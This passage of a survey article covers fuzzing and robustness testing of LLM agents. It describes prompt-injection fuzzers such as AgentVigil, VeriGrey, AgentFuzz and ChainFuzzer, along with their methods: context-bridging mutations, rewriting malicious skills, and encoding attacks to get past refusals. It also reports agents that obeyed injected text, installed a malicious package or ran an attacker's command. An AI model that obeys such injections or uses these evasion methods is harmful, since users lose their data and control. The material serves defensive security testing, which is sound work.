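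Wang and colleagues ran the fuzzer on 142 pairs, with an agent that used OpenAI's o3-mini. They counted a pair as a success if any of the texts worked on it. AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38 per cent of the pairs. The templates that the researchers had collected as seeds succeeded on 63 per cent before any fuzzing, and ten rounds of fuzzing, with three new texts in each, raised this to 71 per cent. Most of the gain over the handwritten attacks therefore came from collecting good seeds. When the researchers started from AgentDojo's attacks instead, progress stopped after about four rounds.

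The five best texts also succeeded on 65 per cent of 173 pairs that the fuzzer had never seen, against 34 per cent for the handwritten attacks. They did not carry over so well to other models:

| Model behind the agent | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil's texts |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (the fuzzer's target) | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

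The fuzzed texts did worse than human-written ones on GPT-4o and Claude. The search had adapted to o3-mini, so a developer who changes the model behind an agent needs to run the fuzzer again rather than reuse old results.

### A fuzzer inside the browser

Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, describes a fuzzer for assistants that read and operate web pages. It creates a hostile page from one of 248 templates, or has a language model write a new one, and opens it in a fresh tab. The page contains a hidden link that the assistant has no legitimate reason to click. If the assistant clicks it, a script on the page records a success. The fuzzer then prompts the language model for a better version, including a description of the last five attempts and the assistant's answers.

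A click on the hidden link is a reliable sign that the page has influenced the assistant, so this oracle should raise few false alarms. However, the oracle misses attacks that need no click. For example, a hostile page can make an assistant add a false claim or a phishing address to a summary. Cohen considers page summaries one of the riskiest features.

The paper's headline result needs more caution than its design. Cohen states in the abstract that AI browsers failed in 58 to 74 per cent of cases by the tenth round, but in the body calls these figures an "illustrative" model and a projection. The test agent is described as an in-house simulation, so the figures are not measurements of any real browser.

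### VeriGrey: tool calls as coverage

None of these fuzzers has a good way to recognise a near miss, such as a text that leads the email assistant to search for the login code and then stop. VeriGrey (Zhang et al., March 2026) records which tools the agent calls and in what order, and uses this record in place of branch coverage. The method assumes that the tester is the agent's developer or owner, who can add the recording code and repeat the user's task as often as needed.

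A campaign starts with one user task and one seed for each attacker goal. The seed is a stock injection with the goal filled in. VeriGrey runs the agent on each seed and stores the resulting sequences of tool calls. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Choose a seed and decide how many new versions to make of it.
2. Have a language model write a new version.
3. Run the agent on the user's task with the new version in place, and record the tool calls.
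4. If the attack succeeds, save the text. If it fails but produces a new sequence of tool calls, add the text to the seeds.

The fuzzer creates one mutation of a seed if the seed made the agent use a tool it had not used before, another if it produced a new transition from one tool to the next, and another if the whole sequence of tools was new. The table below applies this rule to the email assistant, assuming that the stock injections only ever led it to list the messages and read one, and that the runs happen in the order shown.

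| Tool calls | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, read, search | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| List, read, search, search | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| List, read, search, search, search | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| List, read, search | No | No | No | Discarded |

The attacker gained nothing in the first of these runs, but the assistant departed from its task, so VeriGrey devotes more effort to the text that caused the departure.

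Zhang and colleagues also changed how VeriGrey mutates the injected text. Models have become good at detecting instructions unrelated to the user's request, and rephrasing such instructions does not make them more relevant. VeriGrey therefore gives the mutating model the user's request and has it invent a situation in which the task requires achieving the attacker's goal. If the user wants a bug fixed, for example, the mutating model might write that the fix depends on the contents of a secret file. The researchers call this context bridging. The mutating model also receives the failed text and the tool calls that followed it. The pretext needs to be more convincing if the agent never left its original task, while the instructions need more detail if the agent tried to follow them and failed.

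### What VeriGrey found on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues ran 582 campaigns, one for each combination of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, three models and two methods. A campaign ended when it had achieved every attacker goal or used 100 runs of the agent. Campaigns averaged 8.7 goals, so each goal got about 11 runs.

With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey achieved 70.7 per cent of the goals, while a simpler baseline fuzzer achieved 37.7 per cent. A goal counted as achieved if any run in the campaign achieved it. The gap was smaller with the other two models: 47.4 against 36.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 81.7 against 67.6 per cent for Qwen-3 235B, a large open model. In every campaign, the same model ran the agent and wrote the attacks, so Gemini's low figure could mean that it resists injections well or that it writes them badly.

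To find out which idea mattered more, the researchers switched off each of them in turn with GPT-4.1:

| | Without tool-call feedback | With tool-call feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations not tied to the user's task | 37.7% (the baseline) | 44.0% |
| Mutations tied to the user's task | 59.6% | 70.7% |

Tying the attack to the user's task made a larger difference than feedback. Without it, the rate fell from 70.7 to 44.0 per cent, a drop of 26.7 points, although the paper reports 25.8. Feedback added 11.1 points to a fuzzer that already wrote task-linked attacks, but only about 6 to one that did not. This makes sense, since a record of tool calls is of little use if the agent keeps ignoring the injection.

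Feedback mattered most for the goals that AgentDojo labels as hard, which usually take more steps. Without it, the success rate on these goals fell from 43.3 to 21.6 per cent.

The researchers built the baseline themselves. They modelled it on AgentVigil, whose code was not public at the time, but left out most of what made AgentVigil effective. The baseline starts from the same stock injections as VeriGrey, keeps every new text, useful or not, and mutates each one once. It has no large collection of seeds, no scoring and no tree search. The 33-point gap is therefore a gain over plain rewriting by a language model, and it doesn't show how VeriGrey would compare with AgentVigil itself. AgentVigil's 71 per cent doesn't show this either, because it comes from a different model and a different set of pairs.

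### The same fuzzers against four defences

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the GPT-4.1 campaigns on 31 of the user tasks, with one of four defences in place each time:

- Repeating the request: the agent sees the user's request again after every tool call.
- Delimiters: special markers surround everything a tool returns, and the model has instructions to obey nothing between them.
- Detector: a small trained model checks each tool result and stops the agent if it finds an injection.
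- Tool filter: before the agent starts, the model lists the tools it needs for the user's task, and the agent can use no others.

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Goals achieved by baseline | Goals achieved by VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the request | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Delimiters | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Detector | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
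| Tool filter | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

Repeating the user's request cuts the baseline's success by more than half but has almost no effect on VeriGrey's, so a developer who tested only with the baseline would overestimate this defence. This is probably because VeriGrey's texts present the attacker's goal as part of the user's request, so a reminder of the request doesn't expose them. AgentVigil's results fit this explanation. Its texts have no such link to the task, and the same defence cut their success on o3-mini from 71 to 12 per cent, below the 21 per cent of the handwritten attacks. However, AgentVigil's texts were found without the defence and then reused against it, whereas VeriGrey searched with the defence in place.

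The detector stopped most attacks of both kinds, but it also stopped a large share of legitimate tasks. The tool filter did best overall. It doesn't need to recognise hostile text, so better wording helps the attacker only if the tools for the attack are already on the list.

### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

AgentDojo's agents are simple, so Zhang and colleagues also tested two products. The first was Gemini CLI, the coding agent that had ignored a plainly worded injection from an attacker's security scanner. At the time it used both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The user asked it to fix a real bug in Django, a web framework, and then run a security scanner, which the attacker again controlled. The researchers wrote ten attacker goals, five easy and five hard, and gave each group 50 runs. They also let the agent act without asking for permission, which many users would not do.

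VeriGrey achieved nine of the ten goals, and the baseline achieved six. The three extra goals were all hard: sending out the user's command history, extracting private login keys, and planting a command that downloads and runs a script. All three depended on Gemini CLI's command-line tool, which can reach outside the project folder even though many of its other tools cannot.

The login keys are an example of how the feedback works. The injected text twice persuaded the agent to go after the keys, but the agent failed to get them. The agent tried a different command each time, which counted as new behaviour, and a later version of the text succeeded. A fuzzer that recorded only successes would have got no feedback from the two failures.

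With the tool filter on, VeriGrey achieved five goals and the baseline achieved three. One of those three was the planted command, which the baseline had failed to achieve without the filter. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so this is probably chance, and ten goals are too few for small differences to mean much.

The second product was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. Users extend it with skills, each a script plus a plain-language description, and anyone with a GitHub account can publish one. The researchers found 74 published skills that security scanners had flagged as malicious or as possible injections. They chose ten whose harmful behaviour would be visible in the agent's actions and wrote a check for each. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills, running the agent up to 20 times for each one.

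| Model behind OpenClaw | Original skills that worked | Rewritten skills that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

These models are much newer than those in the other experiments, and they resisted nearly all the attacks that real attackers had published. VeriGrey's rewrites were often small. One original skill mentioned a malicious package as a requirement, and OpenClaw noted that the package was missing and stopped. VeriGrey's version made installing the package the first step of the instructions, and OpenClaw installed it. In another case, the new description claimed that the tool needed no human involvement. OpenClaw identified the text as a likely attack but still ran the attacker's command.

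The OpenClaw test has no baseline fuzzer, so it doesn't separate the effect of VeriGrey's feedback from the effect of simply rewriting a skill up to 20 times. It does show that an agent's resistance to known attacks doesn't reliably predict its resistance to edited versions of them.

### Do new tool sequences cover what matters?

The best evidence for using tool sequences as a coverage measure is that they help find attacks, especially long ones. But a measure that guides a search well can still be a poor record of what the tests have exercised.

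The same tools called in the same order can be harmless or harmful. The email assistant searches and then sends whether it forwards an invoice to the accountant or a login code to a stranger, so comparing only tool names cannot distinguish the two runs. VeriGrey's recorder also stores each call's arguments. Comparing those as well could distinguish the runs, but every new wording of an email would then count as new behaviour, and the fuzzer would keep almost every input. Neither comparison would detect a false sentence in a summary, because writing one involves no tool call.

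Chance is another source of apparent novelty. VeriGrey runs each new text only once, and an agent's tool calls can vary between runs, so it will keep some seeds by luck. The ablation suggests that the signal is still useful on average, although Zhang and colleagues report single averages with no ranges.

The other fuzzers measure coverage by results. PromptFuzz uses the share of defences broken, and AgentVigil uses the number of newly broken pairs. Both measures count actual harm and have a known total, so a tester can tell how much of the list remains. However, they cover only the goals and defences that somebody listed, and they register nothing until an attack succeeds. Tool sequences register partial progress, but there is no total to compare them with, because an agent can always add another search.

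A fuzzer might measure harm more closely by recording where the values in a tool call came from. An address that appears only in a message from outside is more worrying than one from the user's contacts, even if the tool and the order of calls are the same. This would distinguish sending to a stranger from sending to the accountant, without treating every rewording as new.

Without a total, a tester also has no clear point at which to stop. If few new sequences appeared in the last hour, there may be few left to find, or the mutating model may only have stopped producing new kinds of input. The tester could also use the forecasts from Best-of-N, which estimate how many more goals would be reached with ten times the attempts. Hughes and colleagues tested them only on random edits, though, and a fuzzer that improves as it goes may not follow the same curve.

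## Do agents also fail on harmless variations of a request?

Miller's first fuzzing experiment used random characters like those on a bad telephone line, with no attacker involved. People who use agents produce similar noise every day when they misspell words, give instructions in a different order or write dates in different formats. If a typo makes the email assistant forward the wrong invoice, that is a fault even though nobody intended harm.

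### Testing without knowing the right answer

A tester who generates thousands of ordinary requests can't work out the correct result of each one. In metamorphic testing, the tester instead changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs the program on both versions and compares the results. For example, a route planner should find the same shortest distance whatever order the towns are listed in, and a tester can check this without knowing the distance. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes a tool for testing language models this way, points out that the test inputs need no labelled answers, so testers can use far more data.

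Suppose the user of the email assistant writes: "Forward the invoice from Harlow Print to my accountant, and put the payment date, 9 October 2026, in my calendar." The tester doesn't know which message contains the invoice. The test runs as follows:

1. Run the original request several times, restoring the mailbox and calendar before each run. Record which message the assistant forwards, to whom, and what it adds to the calendar.
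2. Change one thing in the request.
3. Run the new version several times from the same starting point.
4. Compare the results with the expected relation.

| Change to the request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "invoice" becomes "invioce" | Same message, recipient and date |
| "Forward" becomes "Please send on" | Same message, recipient and date |
| The calendar instruction comes first | Same, though the tool calls may come in a different order |
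| The date becomes 2026-10-09 | Same message, recipient and date |
| "Forward" becomes "Do not forward" | No message sent, same calendar entry |

If the assistant forwards one message in the original runs and an old quotation whenever "invoice" is misspelled, at least one of those results is wrong. The last row is needed because an assistant that ignored the instruction and always forwarded the same message would pass the other four. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists relations of both kinds: extra spaces and synonyms should leave the output the same, while negations and antonyms should change it.

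The original request needs several runs because an agent's behaviour varies between runs of the same request. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation by including an "identity" relation, which leaves the request unchanged.

The tester also has to decide what counts as the same result. The covering note to the accountant will differ from run to run, so comparing tool calls word for word would raise constant false alarms. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) instead counts two versions of a request as matching if they leave the same bookings or orders behind, whatever steps the agent took. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) offers some support for ignoring small differences in arguments. Across 1,140 runs, it found no significant link between those differences and task success, whereas agents that varied more in which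 tools they called, and in what order, succeeded less often. For the email assistant, though, the recipient's address is an argument that has to match.

A metamorphic test can't detect an agent that is consistently wrong. De Zarzà and colleagues gave seven open models 19 science and mathematics problems, without tools, and scored each answer by its similarity to a reference solution. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable, and 79.6 per cent of its scores barely changed when the problem was varied. But its answers had an average similarity of 0.51 to the reference solutions, compared with 0.67 for the much less stable Hermes-4-70B.

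*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three older models, using 36 of the 191 relations that the researchers had collected from earlier work. A failed test in ordinary software leads a programmer to a particular piece of code, but when a language model fails a test, the cause may be somewhere in billions of parameters, and the developer may only be able to reword the prompt or add a check around the model.

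### When the change alters the meaning

A test can wrongly report a failure when a variation makes the request ambiguous or changes its meaning. Suppose the tester writes the date as 09/10/2026, which a British reader takes as 9 October and an American as 10 September. If the assistant enters 10 September, the test reports a failure, although the assistant has read the date correctly by the American convention. A typo can also cause a false failure if it turns "Harlow" into "Barlow" and the mailbox contains a message from a company called Barlow. So can a paraphrase such as "copy my accountant in on the invoice", which might mean replying to Harlow Print.

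Published tests have the same problem. The abstract of *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* describes all eight of its transformations as preserving meaning, but de Zarzà and colleagues later acknowledge that one of them, which adds a contrast with a different scenario, doesn't strictly do so. It was also the transformation that made every family of models less stable.

As a precaution, testers can screen paraphrases before using them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested models on choices such as whether to attend first to a dog or a painting left out in the rain. Two judges checked every paraphrase, and the researchers discarded any that either judge rejected. On the 262 prompts that remained, four models showed no statistically reliable change in their choices. Screening makes a failure easier to interpret, but it may remove the clumsy wordings that real users write.

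### ToolFuzz

An agent can also fail on a reasonable request because a tool's description is incomplete. Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) built a fuzzer, *ToolFuzz*, to find such gaps. They first ran AFL on an agent's tool for several hours, but it found no input that resembled real use. ToolFuzz therefore writes requests that a user might make and looks for two types of error.

**Runtime errors** occur when the tool itself reports a fault. One map search, for example, rejects queries of 100 characters or more, an undocumented limit. ToolFuzz first fuzzes the tool without the agent and finds that a very long address breaks it. It then prompts a language model to call the tool with that address. If the model refuses, the address probably falls outside the documented use, and ToolFuzz drops it. Otherwise, a model writes a natural request containing the address, and ToolFuzz gives this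 to the agent and records whether the tool fails. Milev and colleagues report no false positives for this part, because the tool either raises an error or doesn't, much like a crash in Miller's experiment.

**Correctness errors** produce a wrong answer without any error message, so ToolFuzz uses metamorphic testing. It takes a template such as "Find [venue] near [city]", fills the gaps with synonyms and sends all the versions to the agent. Three checks follow:

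1. Did the agent call the tool with the same arguments each time?
2. Did the tool return the same output each time?
3. Does the agent's answer resemble the one that a language model gives most often when asked the same question?

ToolFuzz flags the requests only if all three checks fail.

The researchers tested 32 tools from LangChain, a software library for building agents, and 35 that they wrote themselves. Of their own tools, 33 were for runtime errors and two for correctness errors. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to write test requests directly, once from the tool's documentation alone and once from its documentation and source code.

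| | GPT-4o, documentation | GPT-4o, documentation and code | ToolFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime: requests tried | 28,824 | 20,440 | 3,297 |
| Runtime: distinct errors found | 38 | 42 | 41 |
| Correctness: requests flagged | 124 | 178 | 1,156 |
| Correctness: real errors | 11 | 15 | 622 |
| Correctness: false alarms | 113 | 163 | 534 |

ToolFuzz found about as many distinct runtime errors as the other methods while making far fewer requests. When it checked for correctness, 46 per cent of its flags were false alarms. That is a big improvement on more than 90 per cent, but it is hard to reconcile with the "low false positive rate" in the paper's abstract. A developer would have to sort the flags by hand, as the researchers did.

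Exact matching probably explains many of the false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, the agent searches for "grocery store near San Jose" in one run and "supermarket near San Jose, USA" in another. These are different strings, so the first check fails even if both searches are sensible. The rewording can also change the meaning, since adding "USA" rules out the capital of Costa Rica. When the outputs differ as well, the decision depends entirely on the third check, a model judge.

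The real errors that ToolFuzz found were useful for improving tool documentation. In one case, an agent was asked for cancer papers from 2020 and used a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. It put "2020" among its search words and got a paper from 2024. The tool could search by date, but its documentation didn't give the syntax. In a separate test on file-management tasks, an agent's success rate rose from 21.5 to 30.4 per cent after a language model used the errors from ToolFuzz to rewrite a command-line tool's documentation. Rewriting the documentation without those errors raised the rate to only 25.4 per cent.

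### Rewording, reordering and broken tools

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of disturbance on 199 single-request tasks. It tested 21 models, nearly all open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. The drops below are in percentage points of accuracy.

| What changes | Example | Typical fall | Fall for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
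| Wording of the request or tool descriptions | A typo or paraphrase | Under 5 | 4.9 |
| The list of tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 | 15.7 |
| Information for choosing between tools | A more expensive tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 | 32.6 |
| The result of the first tool call | A time-out | About 30 | 27.6 |

Typos and paraphrases therefore lowered scores only slightly, and with a margin of error of about seven points, their effect is hard to distinguish from zero. The two largest falls come from tests that are harder than a harmless rewording, because the agent has to read past a misleading name or try again after an error. Larger models were not reliably better at these tests. When tools failed, Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points and Qwen3-8B lost 29.3.

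Gupta found a larger effect from changes to the request, on tasks that often needed several tool calls. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9 per cent of tasks with the original wording and 88.1 per cent after heavier changes, which included paraphrases, irrelevant details and users correcting themselves. Each figure comes from 160 runs of the same 20 tasks, so the difference is 14 runs. Half of the runs included simulated tool failures.

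Training can make an agent depend on details that shouldn't matter. In *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026), a small model was trained on tasks that each listed one extra tool. It then chose correctly 70.8 per cent of the time when the right tool came first, but only 16.5 per cent when a costlier equivalent came first. Training that also varied the order of the tools helped cut this gap to between 10 and 14 points.

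### Have newer models improved?

Early chat models could be extremely sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat. Even changes in spacing, capitals and separators affected scores. In one evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, paraphrasing the prompts changed which models ranked highest.

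Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. A rule that expects a bare letter marks a correct answer wrong if the model writes it as a sentence. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used a model judge instead, found that scores varied much less between prompts, and concluded that the sensitivity in earlier work was "largely an artifact" of rigid scoring. The same may be true of some results for agents. Zhou and colleagues cite tests by Ella Rabinovich and Ateret Anaby-Tavor in which rewording requests and changing the set of tools lowered scores by 13 to 19 per cent. Many of the errors were argument values that didn't match the expected ones, and some of those mismatches may have been harmless.

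*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison across model generations. It tests 24 models on customer-service and search tasks, with noise in either the user's messages or the tools' results. The table shows task success rates on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer.

| Model | No added noise | Noise from the user | Noise from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
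| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 81% | 72% | 61% |

Tool noise reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's successes by 47 per cent and GPT-5.2's by only 25 per cent. User noise reduced them by 13 and 11 per cent respectively, so GPT-5.2 handled it hardly any better. GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model, so the newest ones may do better.

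Much of this noise was far from harmless. Some users contradicted themselves, and some tools returned false information. Wang, Chen and colleagues also tuned the noise to reduce a reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the task solvable. The drops in performance are therefore probably larger than everyday noise would cause.

They conclude that reasoning doesn't protect an agent from noise, but their results are more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22 per cent of its τ²-bench successes to tool noise with reasoning on and 32 per cent with it off. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which studies scoring models rather than agents, also found no consistent benefit. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

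In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their reliability score combines robustness, repeatability and how well an agent predicts its own failures. They say repeatability and failure prediction most need work, so the slow progress doesn't show that rewording is still a serious problem.

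Their measure of robustness to rewording is the accuracy on paraphrased requests divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This can hide failures, because an agent that fails ten tasks after rewording but succeeds on ten others it had failed before still scores 1. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 points overall but also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

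### Noise and attack

An average failure rate is a reasonable way to measure the effect of accidental errors, because users don't choose their typos to cause harm. But an attacker looks for the rare version that works. Suppose one misspelling in a thousand makes an agent take a harmful action. A user who makes one typo a day would probably not see this happen for years. An attacker who tries 3,000 independent misspellings has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, which is why Best-of-N succeeds with random edits.

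The two kinds of test also detect different failures, since a noise test checks whether the agent still completes the user's task and an attack test checks whether it carries out the attacker's. An injection can succeed without any misspellings, and an agent that is good at understanding garbled requests may be equally good at understanding garbled injections. Conversely, the detector in VeriGrey's tests stopped most attacks but also many legitimate tasks.

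GPT-4.1 lost only six points to user noise on τ²-bench, yet VeriGrey achieved most of its attacker goals against the same model on AgentDojo. The tasks were different, so the two results can't be compared directly, but the small loss to noise didn't indicate how vulnerable the model was to attack.

None of these studies measures both tolerance of harmless variations and resistance to attack on the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks, and the studies by Gupta and by Zhou and colleagues include no attacker's goal. Wang, Chen and colleagues include misleading tool results but score only the user's task. AgentDojo measures task success and attack success in the same run but has no harmless variations. If an agent completes fewer tasks when an email contains a hostile paragraph, the paragraph may have redirected the agent or only distracted it. A tester could separate these effects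 by repeating each run with an innocent paragraph of the same length in its place.

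## Which classic checks still work once text has become a command?

An injected paragraph can mislead someone who reads the agent's summary, but it can delete a file, change a record or open a web address only through ordinary code. The model writes a tool call, and a program puts values from that call into a shell command, a database query or a web request. Each has a grammar, so the classic checks still apply. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes language models as a possible new source of untrusted input for sinks in existing software. On this view, a programmer should trust the model's output no more than text a stranger typed into a web form.

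### Following text from source to sink

Security engineers call the place where untrusted data enters a program a source, and they call the data tainted. Source-to-sink analysis looks for a route by which tainted data can reach a sink without an adequate check. Engineers call such a route a taint-style vulnerability.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, give an example from a popular open-source agent, which its developers have since repaired:

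1. A user's message arrives through the agent's web service. This is the source.
2. The model chooses a document-search tool and copies part of the message into the tool's argument.
3. The tool checks that the argument contains a certain keyword.
4. The tool splits the argument at a colon and passes the second half to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. This is the sink.

Programmers have known for decades not to pass untrusted text to `eval`. Agents carry the same risk, but the text now gets there through a model that copies the attacker's words from the message into the tool call.

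Programs that analyse source code without running it struggle to follow this route. The agent picks the tool by name at run time, so the code contains no fixed link between the chat function and the search tool. Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith, an earlier analyser of this kind, on 20 open-source agent applications. Of its 342 alarms, 10 were real. Some false alarms concerned sinks whose input no user could influence, and others came from links that LLMSmith had inferred by matching names.

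### AgentFuzz

AgentFuzz, a fuzzer by Liu and colleagues, scans the code to find the sinks and then runs the agent to test whether a message can reach them.

1. **Find the sinks.** AgentFuzz searches the code for calls to a fixed list of dangerous functions. The 20 applications contained 828 such calls.
2. **Work backwards.** From each sink it traces which functions call which, and collects their names.
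3. **Write a seed.** A language model infers from the names what the tool is for and writes a request that should make the agent use it. If the names are "calculator" and "eval", the request might be a sum.
4. **Run and score.** AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent, records which functions run and gives the seed a score.
5. **Mutate.** It changes the seed with the best score and tries again, for up to five minutes per sink.

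With the weights that the researchers used, the score is:

score = 0.5*m* + 0.5/*d* − 0.2*s* − 0.1*c*

Here *m* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the target tool's purpose. The distance *d* is the number of steps in the program between the sink and the nearest point the run reached. The last two terms count how often the fuzzer has already picked this seed (*s*) and this chain of functions (*c*), so that it doesn't keep returning to the same ones. If a request is rated 9 and gets within three steps of the sink, and the fuzzer has picked it twice and its chain four times, its score is 4.5 + 0.17 − 0.4 − 0.4, or about 3.9.

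Meaning therefore counts for far more than distance, which can add at most half a point and is often unknown because of the missing links in the code. AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities, compared with 27 when the researchers removed the mark for meaning and 19 when they instead replaced its seeds with stock attack prompts.

AgentFuzz mutates a request in two ways. If the agent used the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request to fit the right one. If the agent used the right tool but a condition in the code stopped it, such as the missing keyword in the search tool, a constraint solver finds a value that meets the condition. AgentFuzz then finds the words in the request that the agent had copied into the argument and replaces them with that value.

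Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts harmless test code and checks whether the sink receives it as code. This oracle is almost as clear as a crash. All 34 vulnerabilities AgentFuzz reported were real and previously unknown. They affected 14 of the 20 applications and, according to the paper's abstract, received 23 CVE identifiers, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

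The researchers then replaced the test code with real attacks. All 34 vulnerabilities were exploitable, but 14 required extra wording to get past the model's refusals or the developer's instructions. Liu and colleagues observe that agent developers often rely on such instructions even where a check in code would be enough. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, included an instruction for its planning model to reject any request with potential security risks.

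The paper also claims that AgentFuzz found 97 per cent of the known vulnerabilities, but that list has only 35 entries, and AgentFuzz itself found 34 of them. A manual check gives better evidence. The researchers examined a sample of 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real vulnerability. At that rate, the remaining sinks would contain about ten more, although an estimate based on one case is very rough. AgentFuzz missed this vulnerability because the agent stored the hostile text during one exchange and ran it during the next.

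### ChainFuzzer and routes through several tools

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for routes that pass through more than one tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they mean the agent runs code from a stranger's web page.

ChainFuzzer first looks for tools that contain a sink their own input can influence. It found 199 among the 998 tools in 20 applications. From each one, it works backwards to tools that could supply the input. It links two tools if the output of one fits the input of the other, as when a search returns an address that a download tool accepts. It also links them if one stores something, for example in a file, that the other later reads. Many of the resulting chains make no sense as a task, so a language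 model discards the implausible ones. This left 2,388 chains. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that every link was real in 183.

A tester then has to make the agent follow the chain, which it often doesn't do on the first attempt. ChainFuzzer writes a step-by-step request, runs the agent and records every tool call with its arguments, result and errors. A language model compares this trace with the intended chain and explains where the agent departed from it. The fuzzer then edits the request near the point of failure and runs it again. For example, if a later step needed a file that didn't exist, it might add an instruction to create the file. It accepts the request once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row. On the sample of 200 chains, this repair raised the share of runs that completed their chain from 27.05 to 95.45 per cent.

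ChainFuzzer puts an attack into the user's message or into outside content that a tool reads. If the model blocks the attack, the fuzzer splits, encodes or reformats it. On 100 vulnerabilities with five attempts each, these changes raised the success rate per attempt from 18.2 to 88.6 per cent. The higher rate probably overstates success on a typical route, because the sample contained only vulnerabilities ChainFuzzer had already confirmed.

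It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Of the vulnerabilities, 302 needed several tools, so testing each tool separately would have missed them. Testing an application took 3.4 hours and 11,800 tool calls on average.

The 365 cases are not equally serious. For command injection, which accounts for 121 of them, the oracle checks only that text under the attacker's influence reaches a function that runs commands, and some agents have a tool designed to do this. In 225 of the 365 cases, the attack came from the user's own message. That is dangerous if the agent runs on a company's server, but people who run an agent on their own computer could have typed the command themselves. The other 140 attacks came from outside content and are closer to the hostile email. Even in these cases, the repaired request guides the agent along the chain, so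 the result shows that a route exists but not how often ordinary requests would take it.

### Checking the arguments of a tool call

A schema lists the fields a tool call must contain and the type of each one. Ordinary code can compare the model's call with the schema and reject any call that doesn't match before anything runs. This works very well when the type is narrow. Of the 83 sinks that Liu and colleagues checked by hand, four were safe because developers had strictly limited the input. In an application called BiSheng, the check before `eval` lets through only certain numeric values, so even an attacker with complete control of the model can't get a program through it.

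A schema that requires only "text" or "a web address" gives much less protection, because a hostile value also fits. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend changing the tool so that it inserts values the code has checked into a fixed command, instead of accepting a complete shell command. A tool that makes web requests should accept only listed hosts.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) shows why code has to enforce such a list. It describes TicketOracle, a test application built for the study, whose assistant answers questions about concerts and has one tool, which fetches URLs. The tool runs on the application's own server, so it can also reach an administrative service that is closed to outsiders. Getting a server to make a request on an attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery.

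The researchers tested seven models in April 2026. Without restrictions, requests typed into the chat succeeded against five of them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time. When the researchers added a list of allowed addresses to the model's instructions, all the typed requests failed. They then planted a concert review containing the claim that the list now included the administrative service. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, accepted the claim in all ten attempts, and the other six models never did. The attempts shared one conversation, so they are not independent, and the researchers did not tune their attacks to the stronger models.

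A claim in a review would not have changed a list held in code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event's identifier and that the application build the address, but they did not test this design. If a tool has to accept addresses, the code should convert each one to its standard form before checking it. It should also check redirects, since a permitted page can redirect to a private one.

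### When the model writes the whole query

Parameterised queries still prevent SQL injection if the programmer writes the query and the model supplies only the values. But many chatbots let the model write the query so that users can ask anything about the data, which leaves the programmer with no fixed command to protect.

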